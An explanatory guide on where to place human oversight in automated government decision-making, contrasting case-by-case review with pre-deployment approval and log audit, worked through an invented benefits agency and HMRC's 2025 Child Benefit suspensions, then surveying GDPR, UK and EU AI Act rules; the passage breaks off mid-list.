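# Where to put human oversight in automated government systems: review inside the process, or approval before deployment and audit of the logs

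## Two ways to put people in charge of an automated process

Government agencies use software to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, who owes money, who gets a visa and whom to investigate. These systems make mistakes, so agencies put people in charge of them, which is usually called human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines the term as at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The two main options are to examine individual cases inside the process, before anything happens to the person concerned, or to examine the system before it goes live and check its records afterwards.

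The *process chain* is the ordered series of steps from incoming data to an effect on a person, whether software or staff carry them out. A *decision node* is a point in the chain where a case can go more than one way. A *consequential step* changes someone's money, status, liberty or legal position. Suspending a payment is one, but adding a note to a file usually isn't. With *in-process review*, a person examines the case at a decision node, and the consequential step waits for the result. The other design combines a *deployment gate* with *log review*. A deployment gate is a formal approval that a system must receive before the agency uses it on real cases. In log review, people examine recorded decisions after they have taken effect.

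In in-process review, a decision waits for a person to check it before it takes effect. If a payment stops on Monday and a caseworker opens the file on Tuesday, that is log review, however prompt and careful the caseworker is. An agency that holds a whole week's decisions until someone has checked them is doing in-process review, though slowly. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on the vocabulary of oversight, also treats elapsed time as less important than whether someone can intervene before the output takes effect.

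### Rules count as well as AI

None of this depends on AI. The EDPS counts systems that run on predefined rules as automated decision-making, and so does *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a guide to oversight in American public benefits. Its examples of simple technology are data matching, which compares information from several sources, and assessments that score applicants with a fixed formula. The guide acknowledges that some people prefer a narrower definition of AI, with simple rules treated separately, but it uses a broad one because the risks overlap. Programmers can mistranslate a rule into code, the input data can contain faults that a clerk might have spotted, and nobody is left to apply judgement to unusual cases. According to the guide, when such a system fails, it causes harm on a larger scale than a person misapplying the same rules, and the root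 cause is harder to find.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* places a system in scope if it replaces or assists human judgement. This can include simple rules, a data match that only presents information to an officer, and a system that makes one intermediate decision in a series, even where an officer makes the last one. A check that an applicant is at least 18, where the regulations plainly set that age, is out of scope. This test is a workable way to decide which systems need formal treatment, but it is a weaker guide to where errors come from. Although the age check involves no judgement, a programmer who writes "over 18" instead of "18 or over" will cause it to reject every 18-year-old.

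### One claim, seven steps

The Household Benefits Office, an invented agency, pays a benefit to people on low incomes. Its system compares what claimants have declared with payroll records from the tax authority, much as Australia's Robodebt scheme did. Each week it flags 400 claims as probably overpaid, and 40 of those flags are wrong. Payments on a flagged claim are suspended unless someone intervenes.

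One of the 40 belongs to a cleaner who declared her earnings correctly. An employer she has never worked for mistyped a digit, so another woman's wages are recorded under her identity number. On Sunday night the software joins that payroll record to her claim (the data match) and flags the claim because the record shows more than she declared. On Monday, day 1, the office writes to ask her for payslips within 14 days (the enquiry). On day 15 her payment stops. On day 16 the office posts a letter with the reason and her appeal rights. On day 45 it calculates what she supposedly owes for past weeks and registers a debt. She can appeal, and a hearing officer looks at the case some months later. The suspension and the debt are the consequential steps, because the flag alone does not change what she receives or owes.

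The table shows who could stop the mistake, with each design in its pure form.

| Step | In-process review | Deployment gate and log review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data match (Sunday night) | Nobody | Approvers, months earlier, if they test how often records join to the wrong claim |
| Flag (Sunday night) | Nobody | Approvers, months earlier, if they question the threshold |
| Enquiry (days 1–14) | A caseworker who reads her payslips | Nobody: the software logs her reply and no one opens it |
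| Suspension (day 15) | The caseworker; payment continues until the decision | Nobody |
| Letter (day 16) | The claimant, if she complains and someone listens | The claimant, if she complains and someone listens |
| Debt (day 45) | A caseworker, who must confirm the sum | Log reviewers, if they have drawn her case by then |
| Appeal (months later) | A hearing officer | A hearing officer |

With in-process review, the only safeguard is a caseworker's check in the two weeks before day 15. Clearing the flag is an *override*, a reviewer's decision to depart from what the system proposed. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers stop. If caseworkers clear 20 of the week's 40 wrong flags, the catch rate is 50 per cent and the other 20 people lose their payments. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, lowers the catch rate.

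With a deployment gate and log review, nobody at the office can help the cleaner between the launch of the system and the day her money stops. The people who approved the system months earlier never saw her name, though they could have helped her by, for instance, refusing to approve a process in which replies go unread. After the suspension, her prospects depend on whether log reviewers pick her case. If they pick 20 of the week's 400 suspensions at random, she has a one in twenty chance of being among them. The EDPS objects to sampling in general because reviewers look only after decisions have taken effect, and mistakes in the cases they did not pick may go unnoticed.

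The appeal is available either way, but it is easy to rely on it too much. American benefit claimants are generally entitled to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. But according to Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, claimants often have no lawyer and cannot understand the system they are challenging, and hearing officers often defer to its output. By the time of the hearing, the cleaner has also gone months without the money.

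### In, on and over the loop

Officials will more often see these arrangements called "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human over the loop". The labels are loose, and Baum and Laux try to define the main two more precisely in terms of cause and effect. They consider a person in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and a required sign-off counts even if it has become routine. A person is on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it.

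They find the break between the two hidden inside an established scale of automation levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before it happens. These look like neighbours on a scale, but suppose the human is off sick. At level 5 nothing happens, and at level 6 everything goes ahead. An official can put the same question to the Household Benefits Office: if nobody has reached the cleaner's file by day 15, does her payment continue or stop? If it continues, the caseworker is in the loop, and the office has in-process review. (Baum and Laux call such a person a "gate". The word means something different in "deployment gate", where the approval covers a whole system and not a single case.)

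In Baum and Laux's scheme, log review is a form of on-the-loop oversight they call asynchronous, in which people look at daily logs or weekly audits and correct what the system does next. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight work, applies that term to its own setting, where people reviewed a system periodically. A deployment gate comes closest to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory oversight, in which people set the limits before the system operates. Neither form can change the individual decision. Baum and Laux add that anticipatory oversight requires people to be able to revise the limits in light of how the system behaves; otherwise, setting them is just design. A one-time approval is hardly oversight by that standard, which is one reason to want a *re-approval trigger*, a change to the system or process that sends it back through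 the gate.

"Over the loop" is the least settled of the three terms. The 2020 *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection commission (PDPC) uses it as another name for "on the loop". Someone supervises the system and can take control when it runs into trouble, like a driver who changes the route on a satellite navigation device. In *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, a person over the loop has strategic oversight without detailed control, and perhaps less ability to intervene than a person on the loop. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* uses "human-in-command" as its third term instead. A supplier who promises a human over the loop may therefore mean an operator with a stop button or a committee that meets every quarter.

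In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that people use "human in the loop" to imply safety, much as companies use green language to imply care for the environment, and that indiscriminate talk of loops obscures both the process and its results. That seems right as a warning to anyone reading a proposal. The label matters much less than which step waits for the person and what happens if the person does nothing.

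### Scattered errors and shared defects

The cleaner's case involves a *scattered error*, a mistake that affects one case and can be seen only by looking at that case. Now suppose the 40 wrong flags have a different cause. The system is designed for people who receive one wage payment a month, but some employers pay every four weeks. That makes 13 paydays a year, so in one month their staff are paid twice. The system counts this as a doubling of earnings and flags the claim. This is a *shared defect*, a single fault in the data, rules or model that makes many cases wrong in the same way.

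The weekly count is 40 in both stories, so an official who sees only the count can't tell them apart. But the two designs handle them very differently.

A caseworker who opens the cleaner's file has a good chance of catching the typing mistake, because the payslips name one employer and the payroll record names another. The approvers could not have caught it, since it did not exist when they examined the system. The log reviewers will find it only if their sample happens to include the cleaner's case.

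With four-weekly pay, the advantage mostly shifts to approval and audit. The claimant's file shows two wage payments in one month that together exceed the limit, and the payslips match the file. One caseworker may know about four-weekly pay and clear the flag, while another suspends an identical claim. Pay calendars differ between employers, so these cases are spread across the year and each caseworker sees only a few. Even a correct override helps only one claimant and leaves the rule unchanged. Approvers who run a year of old records through the system before launch could notice that claimants on four-weekly pay are flagged far too often, as could log reviewers who sort past suspensions by pay cycle. Correcting the rule once would then fix the problem for everyone.

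A defect in an automated process keeps producing wrong decisions until the agency stops the cause. The time between the first wrong decision and that moment is the *detection delay*. If the defect produces 40 wrong suspensions a week and the delay is six weeks, 240 people lose payments they were entitled to. The delay matters less for a scattered error, because its cause affects only one person.

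This division has exceptions. Caseworkers who compare notes can discover a shared defect, and a cluster of overrides on similar claims is good evidence of one. Approvers can miss a defect if their test data contain no one on four-weekly pay. Some errors that seem isolated also come from a shared weakness earlier in the process. The mistyped digit is particular to the cleaner's case, but a matching rule that accepts an identity number without comparing the name will let through every such typing mistake, and approvers could have required that comparison.

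### Most agencies combine the designs

Few agencies use only one of the two designs. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, sorts federal systems into four impact levels and combines the designs differently depending on the level. At the two lower levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement, but the department must still publish an impact assessment before launch, test for bias and monitor outcomes on a schedule. At the two higher levels, those duties still apply, the process must also include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. The system also needs approval to operate, from the department's deputy head at level III and from the Treasury Board at level IV.

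Writers who favour one approach tend to keep a place for the other. Green (2021) wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight of decisions as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, then win democratic approval before adopting it. Green would still allow people to review individual decisions if the agency can show evidence that its proposed form of review works. The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. But it concludes that such oversight cannot fix a system's inherent flaws and needs to be combined with public evaluation and approval before deployment.

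An agency therefore has to decide how much staff time to give each part. The Household Benefits Office could send all 400 flags to caseworkers, or it could adopt a *routing rule*, which determines which cases go to a person and which proceed automatically, and send only the claims where someone has replied with payslips. Its approvers could spend two days on the system or two months. Its log reviewers could open five suspended claims a week or fifty. All of this work draws on the same limited pool of staff, so time spent on casework leaves less time to look for the fault behind the flags.

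## Mapping the process and finding the steps that affect people

Before an agency can divide its staff between casework, approval and audit, it needs to know which steps in the process can hurt someone and who looks at the case before each one. It can find out by writing down the whole procedure in order, then going over the list several times.

1. List every step from the incoming data to the last effect on a person, with the settings that govern it: the data window (how far back the records go), any threshold, the wording of the form letter, and what happens if nobody acts. That last entry needs two answers, because a caseworker may not get to the file and the person may not answer the letter.
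2. Mark the consequential steps. Go by what a step does, since its name can mislead. "Opening an enquiry" sounds harmless, but it can include stopping the payment.
3. For each consequential step, ask whether the agency can reverse it and how long a reversal takes in practice. An agency can repay a suspended benefit in full, but by then the claimant may have missed the rent.
4. Mark each check and note whether it comes before or after the step that does the harm. Note too what the person doing the check can see.

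A recent case shows how much the placement of a check can matter. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), moved one check from before a suspension to after it, among other changes. Within three months it had stopped Child Benefit for about 14,000 claimants who were entitled to it. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the process in enough detail to map it.

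### Airline records and payroll records

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. After a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16, so it relies on parents to report a move abroad, and some don't. To find them, HMRC arranged for the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders, to compare HMRC's list of claimants with airline passenger records. The Home Office sent back the names of people who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

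Passenger records are weak evidence of where someone lives. Airlines submit them before departure, so they include people who never boarded. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one such family, whose child had a seizure at the point of departure. The records also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. HMRC knew about such limits from the start. The Home Office had advised that the data could not determine anyone's residency and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

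In the 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants and got 4,262 matches. Before HMRC contacted any of the matched claimants, experienced compliance staff checked Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll tax system, for signs of a UK job during or after the supposed absence. This took some judgement, because a payment might be an occupational pension, the employer might be international, and a company director can stay on a UK payroll while living elsewhere. The PAYE check removed 12 per cent of the matches, and quicker checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed another 2 per cent. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants and found 61 per cent of them ineligible, compared with 50 per cent in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

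HMRC planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work for the 2025 rollout, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, and moved the PAYE check to the end because it judged the check too complicated for them to do at the start.

### The 2025 process on one page

| Step | What happens, and the settings | Does it change the claimant's position? | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
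| Data match | The Home Office searches five years of flight records for absences of 12 weeks or more | No | None |
| Early checks | Staff drop claimants who have died, no longer receive the benefit, already face an enquiry or work abroad for the Crown | No | Before the harm, but blind to most false matches |
| Enquiry opens | Staff suspend the payment and send a letter that asks for evidence within a month | Yes: the money stops. HMRC can restore it with back pay | None beyond the early checks |
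| Claimant replies | Staff read the evidence and may ask for more | The money stays stopped | After the harm |
| Claimant does not reply | After a month, staff end the claim | Yes: entitlement ends, unless the claimant wins a reconsideration or appeal | After the harm |
| PAYE check | Staff look for a UK job as part of the final decision | Payment may resume | After the harm |
| Overpayment | HMRC works out what an ineligible claimant owes for past months | Yes: a debt, open to the same challenge | After the harm |

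The third step matters most. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told MPs that travel data should only start an enquiry, not determine eligibility (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). But this process started the enquiry and stopped the money in the same step, so although travel data alone could not end a claim, in most cases they were enough to stop payment for weeks.

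To justify suspending payments first, HMRC told the auditors that it did the same in similar small-scale exercises and that the law gave it discretion wherever eligibility was in question. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, HMRC gave another reason in an internal document, which was that a suspension would not only protect public funds but also prompt claimants to get in touch and confirm their eligibility. Suspension probably did prompt them, but it left the claimant to bear all the consequences of a false match.

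HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, following guidance, opened enquiries, suspended payments and ended claims by hand, and that it did not use automated decision-making for these steps. These staff were in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, because no payment stopped without them. But they had no routine source of evidence that could contradict the match. A member of staff who sees a long absence in the travel data, and has no payslip or payroll record to check it against, has little reason to hold back the suspension. The map should therefore record what each checker can see as well as where in the process they work.

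### Two more changes, and a border

Like the PAYE check, the data window changed between the pilot and the rollout. In the pilot the Home Office looked for absences in the previous 12 months. In the rollout it looked back five years, which nobody at HMRC had planned and which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The change was within the terms of the data-sharing agreement, and the proportion of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so the change did not show in the totals. But a longer window brings in older absences, including some from before the child in question was born. An official would have a chance of catching such a change by recording the length of the window on the map and checking each new delivery of data against it, but not by watching only the volume of matches.

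HMRC did plan the third change, to the form letter. It had learned from the pilot that it needed more information from people who might keep their entitlement under the agreement on Britain's withdrawal from the EU. So it replaced the six-page letter with a 14-page one containing over 70 questions for everyone whose travel was to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). HMRC did not test the new letter or consult its own customer service specialists. It could not say how many people received it, though it believes they were the majority. A letter like this belongs on the map because every extra document HMRC requests keeps an eligible parent without the payment for longer.

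The travel data also missed people who returned across the Irish land border. A parent who flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and drove north had a record of departure but none of return. The same gap affected everyone who travelled this way. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, and 744 of them (90%) turned out to be eligible.

The pilot probably missed this because nobody looked at Northern Ireland separately. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Athow suggested that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few for the problem to become apparent. That explanation is not very convincing, because if close to nine in ten of those 140 had been eligible, against fewer than half of matches overall, a breakdown by region would have made the problem plain. The early PAYE check may also have hidden part of the pattern by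 removing people with jobs.

### What the fall from 54 to 38 per cent means

By October 2025 HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended the same number of payments. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes with those of the pilot, using HMRC's figures as of April 2026.

| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
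| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by a PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |

The pilot's 54 per cent and the 61 per cent mentioned earlier are both based on the same 2,245 people. HMRC got 61 per cent by dividing that number by the number of enquiries it opened. The auditors got 54 per cent by dividing it by the number of matches investigated, including those that the PAYE check had removed before any enquiry. The auditors did this to compare like with like, but warned that the comparison is still not straightforward and that nobody has audited the underlying data.

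Moving the PAYE check cannot directly explain the fall to 38 per cent, because the auditors counted the people whom the check removed in both columns, regardless of when it took place. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents, once the trouble started. The auditors thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC also said that the PAYE check it brought back in the autumn was less robust than the pilot's and tended to favour the claimant. If so, some of the people HMRC cleared in 2025 were not eligible, and 38 per cent is too low. The five-year window may have had the opposite effect, by bringing in more people who really were eligible. These effects cannot be separated using the published figures.

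The move did change who lost money while HMRC found out. In the pilot, the 527 people with a UK job on record kept their payments and never received a letter. In the rollout, HMRC stopped and later restored payments to 5,327 people like them.

HMRC could have estimated the effect of moving the early check from the pilot data. Of the 3,656 people whose payments it suspended in the pilot, 1,411 (39 per cent) were eligible. Without the early check, it would have suspended payments to all 4,183 people, and 46 per cent of them would have been eligible. In the rollout, the share was 59 per cent. On this rough calculation, moving the check accounts for a little over a third of the rise, and the other changes and the easier standard of proof account for the rest. Even with the check in its original place, almost two in five of the people whose payments HMRC suspended were entitled to the money. HMRC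 nevertheless took the pilot's high rate of ineligible claims as confirmation that it was right to suspend payments immediately.

The headline non-compliance rate also took months to settle. In January 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had confirmed 17,048 people as eligible and 1,109, just under 5 per cent, as non-compliant. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said this was a lot of pain to have gone through for 5 per cent. Marks replied that the rate would more likely end up between 30 and 50 per cent. In a letter to the committee that September, Marks (2026) put it at 39 per cent, or about 9,300 people, with nearly all cases closed.

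The early figure was so low because eligible parents phone quickly, while HMRC closes the cases of people who don't reply only after the deadlines have passed. According to the letter, the number found ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, as open enquiries fell from 10,000 to 500. (The letter also gives 12,800 people as confirmed eligible at the end of December, some 4,000 fewer than Marks had told the committee in January.) Marks had said in January that the people with open enquiries had not responded to calls or letters, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many of the people found ineligible therefore appear to have been counted because they didn't reply. After several months without payment, not replying is fair evidence that someone has left the country, but it is weaker evidence than a foreign address, and the total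 has since fallen by about 300 as HMRC reconsidered some of the cases. Writing down what happens if nobody acts is useful in practice because that default probably decided thousands of claims here.

### The board that approved the data and not the process

HMRC needed outside approval. The Digital Economy Act, which allowed the Home Office to share the records, requires a pilot first. A cross-government board co-chaired by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury reviews such arrangements. The board reviewed HMRC's business case in November 2023 and recommended the pilot. HMRC presented the results in April 2025, asked in June to make the arrangement permanent, and received final approval in July.

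In May, between the presentation and the request, a workshop of HMRC's operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to drop the early PAYE check and lengthen the letter. HMRC did not tell the board, which therefore recommended a wider rollout based on results HMRC had obtained with a check it had already decided to move.

According to the National Audit Office, HMRC broke no rules by doing this. The board is responsible for checking whether the data sharing is lawful, necessary, proportionate and secure, and leaves the compliance process to the department. HMRC had to report variations during the pilot but not afterwards, and it regarded the PAYE check as an internal matter that arose only after the data had been shared. The board told the auditors it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout, though such changes are uncommon. It has since introduced an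 annual check in which departments must declare variations.

HMRC read the remit correctly, but as a result no one approved the process as a whole. The board's approval before deployment covered only the data, and HMRC had no equivalent for the rest. An internal audit in December 2025 found no single senior official responsible for the exercise and no forum tasked with approving the move from pilot to normal operation. The staff at the workshop said they had felt empowered to decide, and nobody formally assessed the risk. An official who maps a process should therefore record who approved each step and on what evidence. For the PAYE check in its new position, the entry would have listed a workshop as the approver and no evidence. The section on approval before deployment covers which changes should send a process back for approval.

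### How long it took to undo

The National Audit Office credits HMRC with making its changes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, as calls from claimants mounted and the press and MPs took an interest. On 29 October it decided to restore the PAYE check for all cases, and by 14 November it had run the check on every enquiry already open, according to the Treasury's written answer to Parliament, *Child Benefit* (2025). Where it found continuing UK employment, it resumed payment automatically, with back pay. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and set up a dedicated team for their calls.

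The detection delay was longer. HMRC began suspending payments in early August and did not stop for about twelve weeks. Most of the harm came late in that period. HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September, then scaled up to thousands. It opened the most, 5,240, in the week beginning 20 October, when it already knew that something was wrong. From that Monday until it stopped at the end of the month, it suspended some 5,600 payments, nearly a quarter of the total. An emergency stop a fortnight earlier would have spared more people than any of the later repairs to the letters. The map can help here too, if it names the person who can halt the suspensions and the figure that would trigger a halt. HMRC had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. It tracked calls, but it had expected those to rise with volume, and complaints about Child Benefit as a whole did not increase.

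For the individual claimant, the reversal could take much longer than two to four weeks. By mid-November HMRC had settled 76 per cent of the cases in which it eventually found the claimant eligible. By the end of December it had settled 93 per cent, which left about 1,000 eligible people with open enquiries. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long it took on average to restore a payment. At 2026–27 rates a family with two children receives £44.95 a week, so a ten-week suspension would withhold about £450. Some claimants told the press about stress and money trouble, and some found the demand for bank statements and medical records intrusive.

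HMRC points out that complaints stayed low and that by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. But it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, so the sum is a poor measure of how much the suspensions harmed everyone else. Before the rollout, HMRC had predicted a small administrative burden for eligible claimants and thought this better than asking every family to reconfirm its claim periodically. That comparison is reasonable if payments continue when the letter arrives, but much less so if they have already stopped.

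### The process redrawn

HMRC started again in March 2026 with the steps in a different order and the PAYE check back at the start. Claimants have a month to answer the first letter and keep their payments in the meantime, so those who reply get in-process review. HMRC suspends payments only for those who don't reply, and then waits another month before making a final decision.

Other repairs deal with the data, which now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel crossings from the Home Office. HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland, and cases in which the child was born after the absence. At first it excluded all travellers from Northern Ireland, but in April it included those bound for other countries again, after finding that their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. Narrowing the exclusion to the route that caused the false matches is a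 good way to repair a shared defect. Claimants also now need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and the long form goes only to those whose first reply suggests that the withdrawal agreement may cover them.

HMRC also limited the number of people it could harm if it was wrong again. It capped new enquiries at 50 a week, then 100 from the second half of April. A separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff rang claimants to ask whether they had understood the letters. Marks told the Treasury Committee that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries by 27 July. The two caps would have allowed fewer than 1,800, so it must have sped up considerably, and it has since moved the exercise into normal operation. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by that date were ineligible, compared with 39 per cent in the 2025 rollout. Marks presents this as a sign of better targeting. That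 is plausible, but five in six cases were still open, and the previous year's figures changed a lot as the slow cases closed.

HMRC had good reason to persist. It estimates that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million, and the auditors urged it not to let the experience deter it from new methods. Child Benefit fraud and error still came to an estimated £270 million in 2025–26, which was one reason HMRC's accounts received another qualified audit opinion (National Audit Office, *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26*, 2026). Parliament's Public Accounts Committee invited written evidence until 3 July for *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), its inquiry into how government manages the risks of new anti-fraud methods.

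With the more careful process, Marks expects the exercise to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government had announced, and HMRC is working with the Home Office to make up some of the difference. One proposal is to lengthen the period over which they look for absences, the same setting that changed by accident in 2025. This time HMRC plans safeguards, so that it does not open enquiries into absences that came before the Child Benefit award or investigate anyone twice for the same absence. Marks says the change will stay within the existing data-sharing agreement, so anyone outside the two departments is most likely to examine the longer period through the board's annual check.

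## Which steps the law says a person must decide

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making to stop Child Benefit, because staff suspended each payment by hand. This matters legally because people in Britain and the EU have extra rights when no human takes a real part in a decision about them. An official who has mapped a process therefore has to check which consequential steps a person must decide, and which question that person must answer. Officers in an Australian department looked at every case, but for more than two years they answered the wrong question.

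### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The article is worded as a right, but the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. At the Household Benefits Office, the suspension on day 15 clearly has a legal or similarly significant effect, but the letter asking for payslips probably doesn't.

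There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A benefits agency will nearly always need the last one, because claimants have no contract with it and can hardly refuse consent. For public agencies, then, Article 22 mainly requires legislation. Parliament can allow software to suspend payments if the law explicitly authorises this and protects the people affected.

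The word "solely" is difficult to apply, and in December 2023 the court had to apply it to a process split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a credit score for a person whom a bank then refused a loan. The applicant asked how the score was calculated, but SCHUFA explained the method only in outline because it regarded the weightings as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

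The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score almost always led to a refusal. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to.

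The ruling shifts attention from the final signature to the earlier step that settles the outcome. If caseworkers suspend a claim whenever the Household Benefits Office's software flags it, the flag may count as the decision, whatever the office calls it. The ruling applies most directly where one body produces the score and another acts on it. It applies less directly to a single agency that holds both the score and the file, but the court read "decision" broadly enough to cover that case too.

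It did not define "strongly". An agency's own override figures are the obvious evidence, but the agency can interpret them only if it has also measured how often the software's flags are wrong. Suppose caseworkers clear 4 of the week's 400 flags, an override rate of 1 per cent. That rate could mean they caught every error, if only 4 flags were wrong, or that they mostly follow the software, if 40 were.

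In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of the circumstances in which a solely automated decision is allowed. That proposal is separate from the 2026 amendment of the AI Act, and an official should check whether the proposal has become law before relying on the wording above.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Article 22 generally prohibited an agency from letting software take a significant decision. The new articles allow it, provided that the agency tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A stricter rule still applies to sensitive data such as health records, where an agency needs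 explicit consent or, in most public-sector cases, legal authority and a substantial public interest.

Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it allows the government to specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

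HMRC's 2025 suspensions came before the change, but they are a good test case. Although staff stopped the payments by hand, their involvement was not necessarily meaningful. They had only the travel match to show whether a family had really left the country, so the argument that a person decided the suspension looks weak. The decisions staff took later, after reading a claimant's evidence, would easily count as meaningful human decisions.

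In Britain, an agency whose decision fails the test owes the person affected the safeguards, but the failure does not by itself make the decision unlawful. An agency that wrongly believes a human made the decision is unlikely to provide those safeguards. They can also come after the decision takes effect, since the person can ask for human intervention once the money has stopped. For most payments, British data protection law therefore permits approval before deployment and review of the logs, with a caseworker available to those who object.

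### What the AI Act will require, and when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the system as well as the decision. Its strictest duties for public bodies apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, because such software does not meet its definition of AI. The Household Benefits Office's comparison of two earnings figures would probably be excluded for this reason, but the definition would cover a model that had learned from past overpayments to predict new ones.

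Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm each match separately. For other high-risk systems, an agency could satisfy Article 14 by having a person supervise the system and step in when necessary.

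According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the agency that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to carry it out. It must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use. The agency must tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. A public authority may not use a listed system that is missing from the EU's database.

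The deployer must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Australian fault described below went unnoticed for 17 months, so an agency that kept logs for only six months would have lost the first 11 months of evidence by then.

Article 27 comes closest to requiring approval before deployment. Before first use, a public body must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights: who is affected, what could go wrong, who will oversee it, and what happens if the harm occurs. The body must also send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when it goes out of date, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But the regulator does not have to approve anything, whereas Canada's Treasury Board must approve that country's highest-impact systems. An agency under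 Article 27 can therefore identify a serious risk, notify the regulator and deploy the system. The 2026 amendment kept the assessment duty, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

None of these duties applies to benefits agencies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include benefits, mainly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

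If an authority puts a system into service before December 2027, the European Union gives it until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes the design before then. Unfortunately, this means that an agency that significantly redesigns an old system, perhaps to make it safer, loses the extra time and has to comply at once.

### Two statutes that set out the design

Germany and Finland have gone further and written into law how cases should reach a person. Since 2017, section 155(4) of Germany's tax code has allowed tax offices to assess a return entirely by software unless there is a reason for an official to handle it. One such reason is that the taxpayer has used the return's field for additional information or a differing legal view. Anyone who thinks their circumstances don't fit the form can therefore send it to an official by writing in that field.

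Section 88(5) governs the software that looks for risky returns. It sets four minimum conditions:

- random selection sends a sufficient number of cases to officials for full examination;
- officials examine the matters that the software has flagged;
- officials can pick cases themselves;
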